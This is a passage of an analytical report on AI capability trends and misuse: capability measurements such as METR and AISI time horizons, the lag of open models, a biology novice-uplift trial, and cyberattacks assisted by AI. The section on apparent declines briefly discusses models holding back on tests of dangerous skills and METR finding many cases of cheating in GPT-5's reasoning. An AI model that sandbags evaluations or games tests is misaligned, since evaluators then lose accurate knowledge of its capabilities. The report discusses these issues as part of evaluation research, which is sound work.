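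*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank production problems. The first refurbished W76 arrived in September 2008, a year late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* puts the price of the new production plant at $50 million. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the cost.

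The auditors concluded that NNSA had kept few records in the 1980s and that almost all the experts had since left. NNSA disputes this in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), saying that it never lost the recipe and that the departures only made it harder to build a new plant. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a recipe is of limited use to people who have never followed it.

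Los Alamos had a similar experience relearning how to make another weapon component. It brought back retirees to explain their methods, and its engineers discovered that a gas leak at the old factory, which nobody would have thought to write down, had been improving the product.

Bad management also contributed to the Fogbank delay. The new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA had planned to practise in a smaller pilot plant but did not. In another article, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning may have mattered more than missing skills. Fogbank is good evidence that a government can lose the ability to make something, but a better-run programme might have recovered it sooner.

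The United States kept its existing W76 warheads throughout, and NNSA developed a substitute material in case Fogbank production failed again. The country did not lose the weapon when it lost one method of production, and it might have kept the weapon even if nobody had ever made Fogbank again.

### Deciding not to build

A society that can build something but chooses not to has not yet lost the ability. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three examples. One is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost a thousandth as much. Opponents cite a lack of safety research, but opposition has also prevented that research. Another example is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Researchers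 ran at least 60 of these trials between 1970 and 2018, but none for covid until several vaccines had been approved.

These technologies may have been less tempting than their enormous benefits suggest. AI Impacts acknowledges that much of the value would have gone to society at large rather than to any single company or government. AI companies can charge for what they build, so they have a much more direct reason to continue.

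The remaining example, nuclear power, shows how limits on use can slow development. For many technologies, the cost of a unit falls with the total number ever built:

$$c(n) = c_1\, n^{-b}$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $n$ is the number built so far, and $b$ measures how fast builders learn. With $b = 0.32$, each doubling of $n$ cuts the cost by about 20%. From around 1970, public opposition and regulation led companies to build fewer nuclear plants, so they were slower to learn how to build them cheaply. In this formula, a halt in building only freezes the cost, because $n$ can't fall. But as Fogbank shows, builders can also forget, which the formula leaves out, and the next unit may then cost much more than the last.

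Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects many more cases. States started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had banned them.

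Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because technologies that nobody built are easy to forget. This is plausible, but some of those technologies might never have worked, and he accepts that the motives for not building them are often hard to establish. He is also cautious about expecting similar restraint with AI. Restraint has been easier when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way, or when one institution controlled the work. AI companies already have profitable uses for their models, and many of them compete.

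For a security planner, restraint differs from loss because it can end more quickly. A government that has paused a programme can resume it, perhaps within months, if the staff and equipment are still there. But a pause becomes more like a loss the longer it lasts. Fogbank production also ended by choice, and restarting it after the staff had gone took about eight years.

### The AI winters

AI has also been through slumps, known as AI winters, in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, when funders and customers lost confidence in it. During the later one, many businesses stopped using expert systems, which were programs that applied rules based on the knowledge of human specialists. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing, according to Verfassungsblog.

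Funding fell, and so did the use of expert systems. A stored program did not get worse at its original task, but its rules went out of date unless specialists kept revising them. A company that let those specialists go could be left with software that configured last year's products correctly but couldn't handle newer ones.

The published methods survived, and researchers kept improving other kinds of AI. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of today's models, may have arrived decades late because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach. The AI winters are good evidence that progress can slow and that people can abandon AI products, but not that the best AI systems became less capable.

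### Keeping a model and training the next one

Someone can run a trained model without any of the skill that went into making it. Its weights are explicit knowledge, which MacKenzie's essay in the London Review of Books calls "effectively immortal". They also last longer than a nuclear warhead, because their owner can copy the file without loss before the disk fails. Modern warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas with a half-life of just over twelve years, and MacKenzie estimates that a warhead left unattended for twenty years would not work properly.

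The essay also describes how machines become useless without the things they need to run, like a washing machine in a house with no power. That could happen to the largest models if chip supplies stopped and their owners could not replace worn-out servers. Otherwise, the history of lost technologies gives little reason to expect a widely copied model to disappear.

Training a better model is more like designing weapons. It takes data, many chips and staff with know-how they may never have written down, such as which small experiments predict the results of a large one or when to stop a training run that is going wrong. Nobody can read that know-how directly from the finished weights.

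But AI know-how is probably harder to lose than weapons know-how. Companies in several countries have it, and researchers take it with them when they change jobs. They also publish many of their methods. They can train and test a small model within a day, whereas weapons designers have had to work without full tests since 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that some tacit skills become explicit as people build them into machines. AI systems that write training code and run experiments do this for AI research, because anyone who copies such a system also copies some of the skill.

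Chipmaking may be the weaker point, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and their engineers rely on long experience with extremely delicate equipment. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a state that wants to make disarmament hard to reverse must dismantle a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. Permanently stopping AI development would similarly have to include chipmaking as well as the AI laboratories.

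A worldwide halt to training would stop new models from advancing the frontier, and would delay only abilities that no model yet has. After a few years, most of the researchers would still be working and could probably resume quickly, but after decades, researchers might have to rediscover a good deal.

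## Measured trends in AI capability and their errors

Nobody has halted AI training, and the best models have kept improving. Several organisations measure the pace of improvement, mostly by tracking time horizons, and their charts are the main evidence that capability grows at a steady rate.

### From timing people to fitting a line

METR, which produces the best-known series, first measures how long tasks take people. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. For each task, METR times skilled people and averages the times of those who succeed. If no one has succeeded at a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Each model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and passes or fails each time.

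METR next fits a curve that links a model's success rate to task length. It writes the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$ as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Setting $p$ to 0.8 then gives the 80% horizon:

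$$h_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $h$ is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when $\beta$ is 1 and 45 minutes when $\beta$ is 0.5. Two reported horizons for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more because they use different success rates.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit the exponential from earlier, $H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$, with doubling time $d$. Taking base-2 logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope $1/d$. If the best horizon is one hour in January and eight hours the following January, it has doubled three times in twelve months, so $d$ is four months.

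METR's first chart, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, gave exactly the same figure for the whole period, 196 days. The match is less reassuring than it seems, because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

### The UK government's hacking tests

The most useful series for security planning comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures hacking directly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target. AISI estimates how long a task, measured by the time an expert needs, each model can complete with an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

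In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend line. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also warned against treating its curve as a forecast or a law.

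Some of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails, we can't tell from its results where it would start to fail, and the fitted curve can stretch upwards almost without limit. These results are therefore good evidence that the two models were better than their predecessors at this kind of task, but they give a poor estimate of the size of the improvement.

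The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the long tasks had inflated times, the newest models' horizons would be overstated and growth would look faster than it was.

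The token limit has the opposite effect, and AISI accepts that the limit and its simple harness understate what models can do. It set the limit to keep results comparable over the years, and because without it the latest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the model starts with a foothold, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that more would still help. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit probably reduces the measured growth in capability as well as the measured level.

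AISI checked whether any single model was responsible for its February result by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is reassuring about the choice of models, but the check does not test the human times, which every model's score depends on.

### Other measurements of the same growth

Other researchers have applied METR's method to hacking. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) tested models from the previous five years on five existing benchmarks. He found that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months but was only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. His follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), acknowledges that each model got a single attempt and that he had relied heavily on estimated human times.

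A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models tested, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts about three hours.

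*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's own latest figures. Using new, harder tasks with checkable answers, METR estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

| Series | Kind of task | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Hacking | 50% and 80% | Up to late 2025 | 8 months |
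| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Hacking | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Peters | Hacking | 50% | About 2020 to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | Since 2019 | 7 months |
| METR's data, as AISI fitted them | Mostly software | 80% | Since late 2024 | About 4 months |
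| Kinniment and colleagues | Mostly software | 50% | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

All of these show rapid growth, and most of the recent doubling times fall between about three and a half and six months. But they depend heavily on the starting date. Lyptus's doubling time is two fifths shorter if the fit begins in 2024. Starting there is reasonable because developers changed how they trained models at about that time. Still, the analysts chose the date after seeing the curve bend, and a planner who starts a fit at the latest bend will always get a fast recent trend.

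The token budget can matter as much as the model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it retry the tasks it had failed, with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. That much growth takes ten months on Lyptus's trend. Some of the gain may be luck, because the model got a second try at the tasks it had failed but did not have to repeat the ones it had passed. Even so, an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could be many months ahead of the published trend.

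Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A point has no everyday meaning, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year is a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the rate in the other series. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the index with METR's results. The index also measures general ability, so it can rise while hacking skill does not improve.

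### How wrong the numbers could be

METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

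The choice of tasks matters even more, and METR considers it the main source of error. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped to about 7 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the estimate dropped because Opus 4.6 is very good at the few optimisation problems among them.

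A new model could in principle beat an old one on every task and still get a shorter 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon, counting its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

Corrections can also produce false declines. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, even though the models themselves had not changed.

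Another problem is that minutes of human work are an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models improving at their usual pace will therefore show faster growth in their measured horizons while they are in that range. METR's best 50% horizon was already about an hour by March 2025, so this can't explain its recent growth. But AISI put Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, and if the difficulty of hacking tasks also rises little over a similar range, that could explain part of the acceleration in AISI's series.

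Fast growth makes some of these errors less important to a planner. If the doubling time is four months and the true horizon is 30% lower than the measured one, models are about two months behind the chart. An error of a factor of two shifts the date by four months. The full interval for Opus 4.6 is more serious, because growing from 5 to 66 hours takes about 15 months on the same trend. Errors in the doubling time matter more the further ahead a planner looks, as in the hospital example.

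The hardest error to estimate comes from testing only tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

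Data from inside AI companies point to a similar gap. Naam calculates that models complete 80% of real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or 9 minutes at Google. The horizons converted from index scores are more than thirty times longer. He argues that charts based on benchmarks badly misrepresent real-world performance, and that the gap is growing.

Naam is persuasive about the level of AI capability, but the case that real progress is slow seems weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate in October was 35%, higher than their March rate on tasks half as long. This suggests that the length of task they could complete 23% of the time doubled in less than seven months. Naam finds slower growth between June and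 October in the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, so the agents may be getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. Researchers may also have given the agents different kinds of task as they improved, which would affect both results.

### Why these charts cannot show a decline

AISI fits its curve to the most capable models at any given time, and other frontier trends work in much the same way. This is a sensible way to measure how fast the best models are improving, but it means a model worse than its predecessor never affects the curve.

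Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published scores in December 2026 that illustrate how a chart of the best score so far can hide a decline. The scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists them for three OpenAI models. In order of release, o1 scored 142.5, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A chart of every model would fall and then rise, while a chart of the best score so far would stay at 142.5 and then rise to 149. The second chart is fairer to OpenAI in this case, because OpenAI still had o1 and had built GPT-4.5 without o1's kind of reasoning training. But that chart would look the same if OpenAI had deleted o1 the day before it released GPT-4.5.

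The charts show when models were released but not when they were withdrawn. Fable 5 would keep its point at 9 June 2026 even though nobody outside Anthropic could use it for most of that month. A score taken around the release date also does not reflect anything that happens afterwards, such as the weeks in which Claude Code performed badly.

A long plateau would be almost as hard to see in the doubling time. Suppose the record is 1 hour in January, 2 hours in May and 4 hours in September, and no model beats it in the following year. A fit that uses only record-setting models gets no new points, so it still gives a doubling time of four months. By the next September it predicts 32 hours, while the best model still manages 4. A chart would show this gap, but someone relying on a planning document that gives only the doubling time could miss it.

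These charts can therefore support the claim that the frontier has been rising, but not the claim that capability never falls. A planner who wants to know what a particular attacker can obtain needs a record of what that attacker could still run on each date.

Models can also appear to decline because they do worse in tests than they could. If a model recognises a test of a dangerous skill and holds back, its expressed performance falls while its latent capability stays the same. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of this, and judged it unlikely that the model had held back (*Progress Report*, 2025). The same check found many cases of cheating, which can inflate a score if testers miss it. Kaplan notes that models have become more aware of being tested, which makes results harder to interpret. A chart of the best results so far would omit a single model that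 held back, but it would show a plateau if all new models did.

### How far behind open models are

Attackers can obtain at least the open-weight models, so planners also need to know how far these models trail the frontier. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first matched the best open one.

In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open model trailed closed models by about three months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains his method. He takes the best open model's score on one fixed version of a general index and looks up when a closed model first reached that score. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

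When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, the same calculation gave 64 days, though the model had not changed in between. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops. Across the major open models Raschka has tracked, the lag on release day ranged from 64 to 175 days, so an average hides much of this variation.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be wider in hacking than in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two recent open models performed like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months that October, compared with 4 months for general ability since January 2026. If the length of hacking tasks that models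 can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 6 to 7 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as the best open one can.

The true lag of open models may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune open models, deliberately or not, to the public questions.

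Many people who could download the best open model couldn't run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla study that lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. On the study's general index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A well-funded group could rent the hardware, but for a lone attacker with one graphics card, the lag is much longer than four months.

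Mozilla's study finds that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That could happen, but it seems more likely that at least one rate was estimated from too few models over too short a period, especially since METR finds a much faster rate for frontier models.

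### What could bend the curve

A fitted line doesn't show what caused the growth, so extending it means assuming that the causes will continue. Computing power is the most obvious possible limit, because training and experiments need many chips and budgets can't grow tenfold every year for long.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January revision, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and the commentary attributed much of the extra speed to reinforcement learning. A developer that spends 1% of its computing on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while using only 9% more computing in total. Once reinforcement learning takes half the computing, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's data by November 2026, since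 a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year. The reasoning may yet prove right, but a planner who had relied on it for 2026 would have underestimated that year's growth.

Progress has also continued when one source stalled. OpenAI has published its models' pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3.

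Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models had nearly identical pre-training loss while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. He considers better algorithms the main cause of recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and many used far fewer. If better algorithms are the main cause, a cap on the size of training runs would slow capability less than people once expected. But developers still need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

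AI may be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

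Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Part of the acceleration is also visible only in unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from one jump at Mythos. METR adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

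METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that because speed doubled without a shortage of computing, chips cannot already have been the binding limit. They could still become the limit later, when AI does most of the research and experiments have to wait for hardware. That seems the most plausible way for the frontier trend to slow without anyone deciding to slow it.

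Governments can also restrict access to chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these rented chips.

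The rule would slow open models much more than the frontier, since Chinese companies make the best open models and American companies make the best closed ones. If a new open model arrives two months behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and releases are six months apart, the lag grows to about eight months before the next release. If releases are a year apart, the lag reaches 14 months, unless another developer releases a better open model in the meantime. Defenders could then have several more months before the next improvement is released openly and can no longer be recalled.

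## From test scores to actual misuse

Better test scores help a criminal only if he can turn a model's answers into action, and they lead to more harm only if his targets don't improve their defences just as fast. Trials with human participants can test the first condition. Planners mostly have to rely on reports of real attacks to judge the second, and these are much harder to interpret.

### Novices in a laboratory

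By 2025, the best models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would help beginners do the physical laboratory work.

Their 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant methods. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts with nobody to teach them. They worked on five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing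 cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Success rate | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three core tasks, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
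| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI. But it was too small to rule one out, because far fewer people finished than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore about as consistent with AI hindering beginners as with AI doubling their chances of success.

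The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The difference between the groups' success rates on that task just missed the usual standard of significance among all participants but met it among those who attended regularly. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people in the AI group succeeded. They then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

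The need for tacit knowledge, which also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, is one reason for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a beginner may miss. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to trust the models somewhat less, while the other group grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

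The trial can't show what later models do. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, where their participants struggled, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also doesn't cover trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Parts of the design made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A planner can conclude that models with excellent test scores in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. Only a trial with newer models can show how much that has changed.

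### What Mythos Preview added

Hacking takes place on computers, so a model can do much more of it without a skilled person to carry out the work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. It distinguishes the skill of finding a flaw in a program from that of developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of a known flaw. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often repair a flaw without building an exploit.

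The evidence is clear for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier disagreement about whether the two models were equal arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because both models nearly solved several of the first benchmarks, which therefore couldn't separate them.

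For discovery, the review found no benchmark still hard enough to be informative, so it used records of real flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase could come from more searching rather than a leap in ability, because Anthropic had also offered the organisations taking part up to $100 million in free use of its models. A company that triples its spending on searching for flaws may well find three times as many with the model it already had.

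The project that maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious, so people spend less time checking its reports.

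Even the exploit results come from tests that lack much of what protects a real company. Tom Quinn, a reporter for the technology site DIGIT, writes that the AI Security Institute (AISI) could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. A planner who accepts both findings still does not know how many more organisations would be breached if the model were on general sale.

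### Attacks on real organisations

The first well-documented case of a largely automated campaign dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed mid-month and traced to misuse of Claude Code. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the model did 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers breached only a few of those targets.

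This is good evidence that capable attackers had begun to hand most of the work to AI. It is weaker evidence of extra harm, because a state agency with enough staff might have breached the same organisations without AI. The 80% to 90% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures AI's share of the work, not its contribution to the campaign's success. Earlier campaigns of this kind may have gone unreported, because a company can detect misuse of its own service but not what people do with open models on their own machines.

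A year later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, described a more general increase, with "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using free harnesses, software that directs AI models through an intrusion. Security professionals had originally used these tools to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

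The NCSC gave no number, so outsiders cannot tell how large the rise was. Some of the rise may come from better detection. The agency says these tools are noisy, which makes them easy to notice, and an organisation that has just read a warning about them is more likely to recognise one in its records.

The NCSC's annual totals don't help, because the latest year ended in August 2026 and the totals may not be comparable from year to year. *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* (Quinn, 2025) reports that the agency handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) gives a figure of 80 for the following year, which would be a fall of more than 60%. But in The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), the agency's head said in April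 that the weekly rate had held fairly steady since October. Four a week for those six months comes to about 100. Either the agency changed what it counts as nationally significant or one of the figures is wrong, so the steep fall in the annual totals may not have happened.

Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. *Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, gives 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year. *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص* (2026), an Arabic news article from El Balad, gives 303 reports for September and 830 for the first 16 days of October, a fivefold rise in the daily rate.

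A second Japanese count shows a much smaller jump. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) cites a survey in which MM Research Institute, a market research firm, counted 454 leaks from cyberattacks between January and September 2026, up 49% on the same period of 2025. By 13 October the total had reached 485, and the 31 leaks added in those 13 days amount to a daily rate only about 40% higher than in the first nine months.

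The two counts may differ because one attack can lead to several reports to the regulator. When attackers break into a cloud provider, each of its customers may have to file one. MM Research Institute relies on public announcements and news stories, and *Se disparan las filtraciones de datos por ciberataques* (2026), a Spanish account of the survey, explains that the institute removes duplicates by comparing the names of organisations and services. The institute may also have missed some October attacks that were not yet public. Duplicates probably don't explain the whole rise in the regulator's figures, though, because reports affecting more than a million people went from 5 in September to 22 in the first half of October, and small customers filing separately would not produce those.

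Neither count records whether the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it. Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports that the total number of breaches fell from 21,007 to 19,417 in the last full financial year. That total includes many cases of hospitals giving documents to the wrong patient or companies misdirecting credit cards, so it is a poor guide to whether hacking rose or fell.

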